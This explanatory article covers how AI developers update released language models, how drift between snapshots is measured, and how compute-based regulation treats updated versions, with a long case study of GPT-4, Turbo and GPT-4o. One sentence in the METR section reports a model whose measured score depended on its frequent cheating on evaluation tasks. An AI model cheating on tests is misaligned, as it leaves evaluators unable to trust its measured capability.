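# How AI models change in capability after release, and how regulation treats the updated versions

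## How a released model is built and updated

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models under names like GPT-4 or Claude, and usually train them further after release. They release the result as a new version, sometimes under the same name, and it may write better software or solve harder mathematics than the original. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models, and several of their rules use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. How those rules treat an updated model depends partly on what an update is, and understanding that requires knowing how developers build a model.

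### From base model to product

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, when the network learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Pre-training produces the base model, which holds most of the knowledge that later versions use. The base model only continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training, which includes all the training after this stage, turns the base model into an assistant.

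Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and post-training, called mid-training, in which they continue pre-training on new or selected data such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between the two, usually shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Because the term has no agreed definition, a developer that puts an old base model through a large new round of mid-training could call the result either an update or a new base model.

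Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow a model through every stage, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timetable for the 32-billion-parameter version. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days on 512 and later 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Mid-training took a day and a half, with two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged. Training on long documents took another day. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The team used the same base to make a "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly. They later ran the last stage of the Think model's training for longer and published the stronger result as Olmo 3.1 Think. This is a post-training update, a new version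 of a released model made by further training on the same base. Outsiders know the versions share a base because the institute published the weights from every stage.

When a developer releases a model, it freezes one set of weights as a snapshot and usually puts a date in the name. For example, gpt-4-0613 is the GPT-4 snapshot of 13 June 2023. The developer can also offer an alias, such as gpt-4, and later point it to a newer snapshot. Customers' programs that use the alias then get answers from different weights, even though the name they request hasn't changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls gpt-4-0613 an incremental update and the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot of April 2024 a more substantial one. These labels describe the size of the change, not whether either snapshot was built on the original GPT-4 base. For closed models, whose weights the developer keeps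 secret, outsiders often infer a shared base from price, speed or style, without confirmation from the developer.

The snapshot runs inside a scaffold, software that gives the model prompts and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and lets it try again when an attempt fails.

### What post-training does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the network to make those answers more likely. This changes most of the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published weights from before and after supervised fine-tuning and found that only 6% to 15% had stayed the same. Too much fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks unlike its training examples. *EvoLM*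 (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch. Scores on mathematics like that in the training examples rose until about eight passes over the data, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four passes and then fell.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the network towards that answer and away from the other. Developers use it largely to shape tone, length and refusals, though Ettinger and colleagues report that it also improved Olmo's reasoning beyond what fine-tuning alone could achieve. Preference training leaves far more of the network's weights unchanged than fine-tuning does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that after direct preference optimisation, a common method, 81% of the weights were unchanged in a model with 8 billion parameters and 95% in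 a model with 70 billion from the same family.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task and a program scores them, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After more than 8,000 training steps, 86% of the weights were within 0.00001 of their original values, and the weights that had changed more were spread across nearly every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to the training text, because a model that learns from its own attempts, or from similar text, needs little adjustment.

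It is less clear how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. When Qi and colleagues continued it past about four passes over the data, the share of problems their model solved at least once in sixteen tries fell sharply, while the share of its tries that were correct kept rising. They conclude that the training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. Their model had only a billion parameters and was trained on school and competition mathematics, so the result may not apply to the largest systems. Either way, a model that is right more often is more capable for a user who sees only one answer.

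The share of weights that an update changes is thus a poor guide to the update's importance. Outsiders can calculate this share only when the developer has published both versions.

### Five changes behind one name

Someone who finds that a familiar model has become better, worse or just different may be looking at any of these:

| What changed | Weights | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New weights on the same base | Further training adjusts them | Gains or losses in skill, new habits |
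| A new base | A fresh pre-training run replaces them | Broad change, including in what the model knows |
| The system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words | Same | Different tone, topics or refusals |
| Tools, or the thinking time the model may spend before it answers | Same | Success or failure on harder tasks |
| A serving fault, an error in the software or hardware that runs the model | Same | Worse or erratic answers until engineers fix it |

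A model's capability can change a lot without any change to its weights. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair problems, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, with no update to the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Epoch AI therefore records the thinking setting along with the snapshot, so the 7 August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini at "medium" has a separate entry from the same snapshot at any other setting. How a model is served also matters to testers. Before measuring an open model, the nonprofit METR looks for a provider that runs it stably and correctly, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

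Capability drift is a change, up or down, in what successive versions of a released model can do when measured the same way, whereas behaviour change is a change in how a model tends to answer. For example, a model that begins to refuse medical questions has changed its behaviour but may know as much medicine as before. To isolate drift, a tester has to query dated snapshots and keep the prompt, tools and thinking time fixed. Even then, the tester cannot tell from the results whether two closed snapshots were built from the same base model.

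### Three measures of capability

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests for the fix and still passes the tests that worked before. OpenAI produced the set with the team behind the original benchmark, after 93 programmers had screened 1,699 problems. The screening removed 68.3% of them for being too vague, unfairly tested or otherwise faulty.

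The main weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that models have seen some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems are a sixth of the whole set, so a model that had not seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The problem is worse when comparing two versions of one model, because further training can add both skill and memory of the answers, and the score does not separate them.

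The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids reliance on any one test by pooling 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model with capability 140 to 72% for one at 150. These numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, because Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to those two.

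The index has the same faults as the tests it combines, chiefly that developers can train towards well-known ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. A smaller problem is that Epoch refits the whole scale each time it adds data, so a model's score can change without being retested. When two versions are compared, both scores should come from the same edition of the index.

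METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unsupervised, and the model usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours.

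The main weakness is imprecision, which gets worse as models outgrow the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reported having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat firmer, because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but the same author saw little point in caring whether a model beats the previous best by 10% or by 20%. Many updates are about that size. Choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent results by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's frequent cheating. By May, METR was marking anything above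 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is

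C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. (These are not the *C* and *D* of Epoch's formula.) The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should move. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion gives about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, and mid-training and the long documents add some 5%. Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly, because the model must also generate its attempts, including any that the developer then discards.

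A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times Olmo's figure. Compute suited lawmakers because a developer has to plan and pay for it, and so knows the amount before there is any model to test, whereas capability results arrive later and vary with the scaffold. Scaling laws also gave a scientific reason to expect compute to help indicate a model's capability. These are regularities, found across many training runs, that tie more pre-training compute to lower error in predicting text.

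Training compute is less closely tied to useful skill. Qi and colleagues spent the same pre-training compute on a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. After identical further training, the smaller model scored 20.1% on mathematics and the larger one 15.7%. In another experiment, a small model pre-trained on 160 billion tokens scored 6% on school mathematics after fine-tuning. Adding 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, before the fine-tuning raised the score to 21%, so just under a third more compute more than tripled the result. These were tiny models and a narrow test, but developers make the same kind of choice about how to use compute whenever they train a released model further. A threshold based only on total compute would count the extra third without reflecting how much the model had improved.

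The European Commission has held since July 2025 that later versions of a model made by the same developer count as the same model. This leaves open when anyone must examine those versions again, and what happens when a later version can do more if duties attach only when the developer trains or first releases the model.

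## 2023: the first measurements of change between GPT-4 versions

OpenAI first updated GPT-4 on 13 June 2023, three months after launching it. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and a new version of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and gave two weeks' notice that the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned both models to produce function calls, structured requests that other software can carry out. It did not say whether gpt-4-0613 had the same base model as its predecessor, gpt-4-0314, though it probably did, given how soon the update came.

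By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting quality to save money, which the company denied. That month, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford University and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, published measurements that seemed to prove the users right. They had put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use to query a model.

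### The prime-number test

The result that drew the most attention came from 500 questions asking whether a given number was prime. The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that some headlines then declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

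All 500 numbers were prime. Two Princeton computer scientists pointed out what this does to the score in Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Suppose a share *p* of the test numbers are prime, and the model is right about a share *a* of the primes and a share *b* of the composites (numbers that do have smaller factors). Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

A model that always outputs "prime" has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its accuracy is *p*. It scores 100% on a primes-only test, 50% on an even mix and 0% on composites. A model that always outputs "composite" scores 0%, 50% and 100% on the same tests. If an update changes the fixed answer from "prime" to "composite", the score on the primes-only test falls from 100% to 0%, although neither version can do the arithmetic.

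Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the four snapshots on 500 composites. The March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four were guessing and were equally bad at the task. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data might have contained more composites than primes, which would have changed GPT-4's default answer.

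Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their paper, citing the critique, and added composites to the test. On the new test, the March version of GPT-4 scored 84% and the June version 51%. The June score closely fits the critics' account, since a model that correctly classified 2.4% of primes and every composite would score 51.2% on an even mix. The March score is harder to explain that way. If the mix was even and the March version still classified 97.6% of primes correctly, it must also have classified about 70% of composites correctly, which is too many for a model that nearly always answers "prime".

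The two teams probably used composites of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have such a factor, so an unrestricted sample would be mostly easy cases. The March snapshot wrote out its steps and could have correctly identified many of these as composite while still guessing at the hard ones. It still got at least one easy case wrong. In a transcript in the revised paper, it divided 4323 by 3, got exactly 1441, reported a remainder that doesn't exist and declared the number prime.

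Some of the fall therefore remained after the correction. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the June snapshot ignoring the instruction to think step by step, and Narayanan and Kapoor also found that it just answered yes or no. A task that Chen and colleagues added in the revision shows the effect more clearly. The model had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt did not ask for steps, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Asking for steps raised the scores to 83.6% and 35.2%. The March snapshot improved by working through the problem, whereas the June snapshot mostly skipped the working and answered that there was one happy number. Neither team looked for a prompt that would get it to write out its steps, so the June snapshot may have lost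 the skill or just not used it.

### Code and the other tasks

The first version of the paper had four tasks and the revised version had eight:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites | Correct | 84% | 51% | Rose |
| Happy numbers | Correct, with steps requested | 83.6% | 35.2% | Rose from 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | Rose from 2.0% to 8.0% |
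| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | Rose by 2 points |
| Programming exercises | Reply runs as it stands | 52% | 10% | Fell from 22% to 2% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | Fell by almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | Fell by 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | About 25% | About 27% | Rose by about 2 points |

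The programming result has the same kind of flaw as the prime test. Chen and colleagues sent each reply, unedited, to LeetCode, a website that checks solutions to programming exercises. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the replies from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A user in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, then passed on a new count. With the marks removed, the June snapshot solved 35 of the 50 exercises, against 26 for the March snapshot. The revised paper reports the same figures as 70% and 52%.

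Removing a few characters thus turned a fall of 42 points into a rise of 18. The rise does not prove a gain in skill, because it amounts to only nine exercises out of 50, and some solutions had been public since December 2022, so the later snapshot may have been trained on them. The broken formatting was still a fault for any customer whose software ran the replies directly.

Formatting also affected the Wikipedia task, this time in favour of the June snapshot. The test used a popular scaffold called LangChain, which required replies in a fixed format. In one example, the March snapshot found the right answer, but LangChain could not read the reply and returned an error. Much of the jump from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore reflect better formatting rather than better research.

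The medical exam comes closest to a plain test of knowledge, and the score fell by only about four points. However, 12.2% of the answers were different in June. Between 4% and 8% of all answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would partly explain the falls. In separate tests, the March snapshot complied 99.5% of the time when told to answer yes or no in square brackets, and the June snapshot 0.5%. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The bracket result exaggerates the problem, because the June snapshot did use the brackets and failed only by capitalising the first letter of its answer. The June snapshot followed single, simple formatting instructions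 about as well as the March one, but did worse when it had to combine two, by 24 points for one pair and 9.2 for another. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change. The explanation also fits poorly with the Wikipedia task, where the June GPT-4 seems to have followed the required format better.

In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability from the model. The data support the first claim. The second holds for code, where removing the formatting was enough, but was still a guess for the step-by-step tasks. They had also argued that capability should stay largely the same between versions, because it comes from pre-training, which developers don't repeat, while fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour. That is a reasonable starting assumption for an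 update made in three months, but it still needs to be tested.

### Losses hidden in the average

A company whose software is built on a model may care little whether a failure comes from lost capability or changed behaviour. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) took the customer's point of view in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* They studied one common task, deciding whether a comment is toxic, using 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from GitHub. They tested five models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, but no version of GPT-4. Each model received four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a longer one that explained what counts as toxic, and a short one with two examples.

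The team treated every pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, which gave ten pairs. Testing each pair with four prompts on two datasets produced 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and 70.2% of those falls were larger than five points. Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports such reversals in more recent open models, even where the newer model scored higher overall.

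The 58.8% figure is weaker evidence about ordinary updates than it seems, because most of the ten pairs compare separate products, some more than a year apart, and the study does not establish which of them share a base model. Only one pair, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, consists of successive snapshots behind the same alias. For that pair, accuracy fell in three of eight comparisons, only once by more than five points, and the average change was close to zero.

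That pair also shows how much the choice of prompt matters. On the Civil Comments data, accuracy with the plain instruction fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with the two examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. With the best of the four prompts for each snapshot, accuracy went from 91.5% to 92.8% on that data and from 86.8% to 86.2% on the GitHub data. By this rough measure, the model's capability at the task hardly changed, though a customer who kept the plain instruction would have seen a serious failure.

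The Civil Comments sample has a problem similar to the original prime test's. Only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The GitHub sample was 42.5% toxic. When OpenAI moved from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on Civil Comments and fell by 16.8 on GitHub. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method caused the changes. The same pattern would appear if the newer model answered "non-toxic" more often, which would also explain why 90% of the right-to-wrong changes on GitHub occurred in toxic discussions.

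### Telling a change from noise

Someone comparing two dated snapshots should therefore use test sets on which a model can't score well by always giving the same answer, and try several prompts on each snapshot. In July 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that new versions might do worse on some tasks and promised not to change pinned snapshots in ways that affect their output. Models with fixed names may still be worth checking, because *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that answers shifted between June and August under a Claude model name that Anthropic documents as fixed.

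A model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been updated, so a tester also needs to measure that variation. Chen and colleagues did this for the opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was a real difference between versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself a null test and cites these two figures as the closest published precedent.

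Counts of answers that go from right to wrong need the same check. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) warns that a change seen in a single run may be noise, and that a single run can also miss a large drop in an answer's reliability. Ma and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking each question 20 times. In 63.8% of the right-to-wrong cases the model had given the same answer every time, so noise is unlikely to account for most of them.

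The size of the noise depends on the test. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successive generations of four open model lines, using three prompts and samples of 200 questions. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance if the models had not changed. Chen and colleagues do not report how much scores on the medical exam varied between repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's four-point fall on that exam was noise.

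## November 2023 to 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the question of a shared base

OpenAI's next update changed far more than the June one. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo as gpt-4-1106-preview. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 128,000 tokens (more than 300 pages), compared with 8,000 or 32,000 for GPT-4, depending on the version. Turbo's knowledge extended to April 2023, while the original GPT-4's ended in September 2021, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo model that supports 128k tokens and more*. Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for the 8,000-token GPT-4.

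OpenAI released new Turbo snapshots in January and April 2024. In May it released GPT-4o, which was half the price of Turbo and twice as fast, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August and November.

The evidence that these models were retrained from the original GPT-4 base covers only some of the intervals between them. People often describe all of them that way, but OpenAI did not say so in its launch announcements for Turbo and GPT-4o. If they did all share that base, their scores would show how much a developer can get out of one base in twenty months.

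### Scores for eight snapshots

OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, covers six of the eight snapshots, using the same simple instructions for each. Three of its tests appear below: GPQA (graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The index scores all come from one edition of Epoch AI's index, and the time horizons are METR's January 2026 re-estimates.

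| Snapshot | Released | GPQA | MATH | SimpleQA | Epoch index | METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | – | – | – | 126.2 | 3.5 min |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | – | – | – | 121.9 | – |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 42.5% | 64.3% | – | 126.0 | 3.6 min |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | 41.4% | 64.5% | – | – | – |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | 49.3% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 127.6 | – |
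| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 49.9% | 76.6% | 39.0% | 128.8 | 5 to 6 min |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | 53.1% | 75.9% | 40.1% | 129.1 | – |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 20 November 2024 | 46.0% | 68.5% | 38.8% | 129.4 | – |

The largest rise on GPQA and MATH came between the January and April 2024 snapshots of Turbo, which were less than eleven weeks apart. The GPQA score rose by 7.9 points and the MATH score by 8.9, and scores also rose on the other four tests that OpenAI ran on both snapshots. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* lists similar gains, from 42% to 47% on a subset of GPQA called Diamond and from 40% to 47% on the hardest MATH problems. These results fit Epoch's description of the April snapshot as a more substantial update than the incremental one of June 2023. Even so, when Epoch compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it had no result for the original GPT-4 on one mathematics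 test and used the April snapshot instead. It called the resulting gain a loose lower bound.

Turbo's scores had barely moved between November and January. The change from Turbo to GPT-4o in May was also small on most tests, at 0.6 points on GPQA and 3.2 on MATH, although the SimpleQA score rose by almost 15 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* reports gains of two points on GPQA Diamond and four on the hardest MATH problems. OpenAI described GPT-4o as matching Turbo on English text and code, with the main improvements in other languages, images and audio.

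OpenAI and Epoch AI got different results for the last GPT-4o snapshot of 2024. Between May and November, GPT-4o's MATH score fell by 8.1 points in OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* shows a fall of only one point on the hardest MATH problems, from 51% to 50%. OpenAI warns that its tests are sensitive to prompting, so the November snapshot may have responded badly to OpenAI's prompt, much as the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. The two organisations also used different sets of problems, which could explain part of the gap.

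It is hard to tell whether the first Turbo was more capable than the original GPT-4. OpenAI said it was, but its table of results starts with Turbo, so it omits the original. The two have almost the same score in Epoch AI's index, but Epoch labels its Turbo entry November 2023 and dates it 25 January 2024, so the entry could describe either snapshot. The original GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which contains every other score in the column. Epoch reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and in the scores above, neither of OpenAI's 2023 updates scored higher than the first snapshot.

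Another edition of the index shows a larger gain over the same twenty months. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists the original model at 122, and the page for the November 2024 GPT-4o lists that version at 129. The gain is therefore about seven points in this edition, compared with about three in the other. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, and with scores centred on 50%, a three-point gain would correspond to a rise of about 16 percentage points and a seven-point gain to about 35.

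METR's evidence that Turbo improved on the original GPT-4 has mostly disappeared. METR first estimated time horizons of 5.4 minutes for the original and 8.5 minutes for the November Turbo. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and lowered the estimates to 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, with 95% intervals from 1.6 to about 7 minutes for both. The comparison is not quite fair to Turbo, because METR ran the original on its older testing software, Vivaria, and moved most other models to its replacement, Inspect.

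The choice of evaluation software can affect a model's measured time horizon more than an update does. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o's Vivaria result and an older METR estimate for the April Turbo, which Epoch's pages list as about 6.6 minutes. If Vivaria also favoured the original GPT-4, the first Turbo could have made a modest gain that the nearly equal figures for the two models don't show. All the re-estimates predate the statistical correction that METR made in March 2026.

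### GPT-4 Turbo: newer knowledge at a lower price

OpenAI called GPT-4 Turbo the next generation of GPT-4 but did not say which base model it was built on. Outsiders have to infer this from its knowledge cutoff, context window and price.

The cutoff is the most useful of these, because it moved forward by nineteen months. Post-training can teach a model some facts, but broad knowledge of recent events requires training on a large amount of recent text. OpenAI could have done this by continuing to pre-train the GPT-4 base or by pre-training a new one. It considered continued pre-training practical, because when it announced Turbo it also offered to build custom versions of GPT-4 for organisations with billions of tokens of their own data, which could include additional pre-training on the customer's field. The new cutoff is therefore strong evidence that the update involved more than post-training,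 but only weak evidence that OpenAI trained a new base.

The longer context window is weaker evidence of a new base, because a developer can extend the window of an existing base by training it on long documents, as the Olmo 3 team did in about a day.

GPT-4 Turbo's lower price suggests a smaller network, which would do fewer calculations per token. OpenAI advertised input at a third of GPT-4's price and output at half, but the gap was wider for long documents. The 32,000-token version of GPT-4 cost $60 per million input tokens, six times Turbo's price, and $120 per million output tokens, four times Turbo's price. A smaller network would need its own training run, perhaps one in which it learned to imitate GPT-4's outputs.

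However, a developer can lower its prices by running the same network more cheaply, for example by storing its weights less precisely, or by accepting a smaller profit. OpenAI said only that it had optimised Turbo's performance. It had also charged twice as much for the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 as for the 8,000-token version, so its prices depended on more than the number of weights.

GPT-4 Turbo could be the GPT-4 base after a large round of further pre-training, or a new and probably smaller base. OpenAI has confirmed neither. The difference would matter under a rule based on training compute, because further pre-training would add to the compute already used for GPT-4, while the count for a new base would start from zero. In either case, the change between the June and November 2023 models isn't evidence of what post-training alone achieves.

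### GPT-4o: a new tokenizer and a network for sound and images

The evidence for a new base is stronger for GPT-4o, mainly because OpenAI changed the tokenizer. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers normally choose the tokenizer before pre-training, since the network learns a separate set of weights for every token.

Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the network represents each token as a list of *d* numbers. The network stores these lists as the rows of a matrix *E* with *V* rows and *d* columns, and when token number *i* arrives, it looks up row *i*. After the token has passed through all the layers, the network has a new list of *d* numbers, *h*. It then uses a second matrix *U*, also with one row per token, to score each possible next token:

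score of token *i* = *Uᵢ* · *h*,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next.

Pre-training adjusts *E*, *U* and all the layers between them together. With a different tokenizer, number *i* may stand for a different piece of text, so the network would look up the wrong row for its input and score the wrong token for its output. The middle layers would also receive text split in unfamiliar ways. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, OpenAI's sample greeting went from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 90 to 31 in Hindi. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations would not fix all of this.

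A developer could still convert an old base by keeping the rows for tokens that appear in both vocabularies, estimating the missing rows, and continuing pre-training until the network had adapted. The English greeting shrank only from 27 tokens to 24, so many English tokens may have carried over, which would make conversion easier. But the developer would need to train on a lot of text to recover the old performance, which goes beyond an ordinary post-training update. A new tokenizer is therefore strong evidence of new pre-training, though it does not prove that OpenAI started from random weights. An unchanged tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base, because a developer can use the same tokenizer for many separate bases.

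OpenAI's description of the training also suggests a new base. In its earlier voice mode, one model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model turned the reply into speech. This took an average of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had trained "a single new model end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", which responded to speech in an average of 0.32 seconds. OpenAI repeats in its safety report that it trained GPT-4o end-to-end, which means that errors on sound and images adjust the same weights as errors on text.

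This description alone leaves some doubt, because companies use "new model" loosely and a developer can train an existing text model further to handle images. Turbo already had a version that accepted images. A network that also takes in and produces sound is a bigger change, and because the tokenizer changed too, it is harder to explain as a retrained GPT-4.

GPT-4o answered 39.0% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for the Turbo snapshot released five weeks earlier, although the two were close on science and mathematics. Knowledge of obscure facts probably depends more on pre-training and network size than on post-training, so the gap is a further clue about whether the two models share a base. For example, the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% on MATH, not far below GPT-4o, but only 9.5% on SimpleQA. Turbo might have scored lower partly because it declined to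 answer more often, so the gap may overstate the difference in knowledge.

Given these clues, GPT-4o probably has a new base, and it is implausible that OpenAI made it by post-training the base of GPT-4 or Turbo. Oddly, this probable change of base in May 2024 had little effect on science and mathematics scores, while a much larger gain came a month earlier, between two snapshots of Turbo.

### Updates within one name

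The GPT-4o snapshots of May, August and November 2024 are the best candidates for post-training updates of one base. At launch, OpenAI said it would work on "usability via post-training" over the following months as part of preparing the audio features. The snapshots' SimpleQA scores also stayed between 38.8% and 40.1%, while their MATH scores varied by 8 points. OpenAI could have continued pre-training between snapshots, so the shared base remains an inference.

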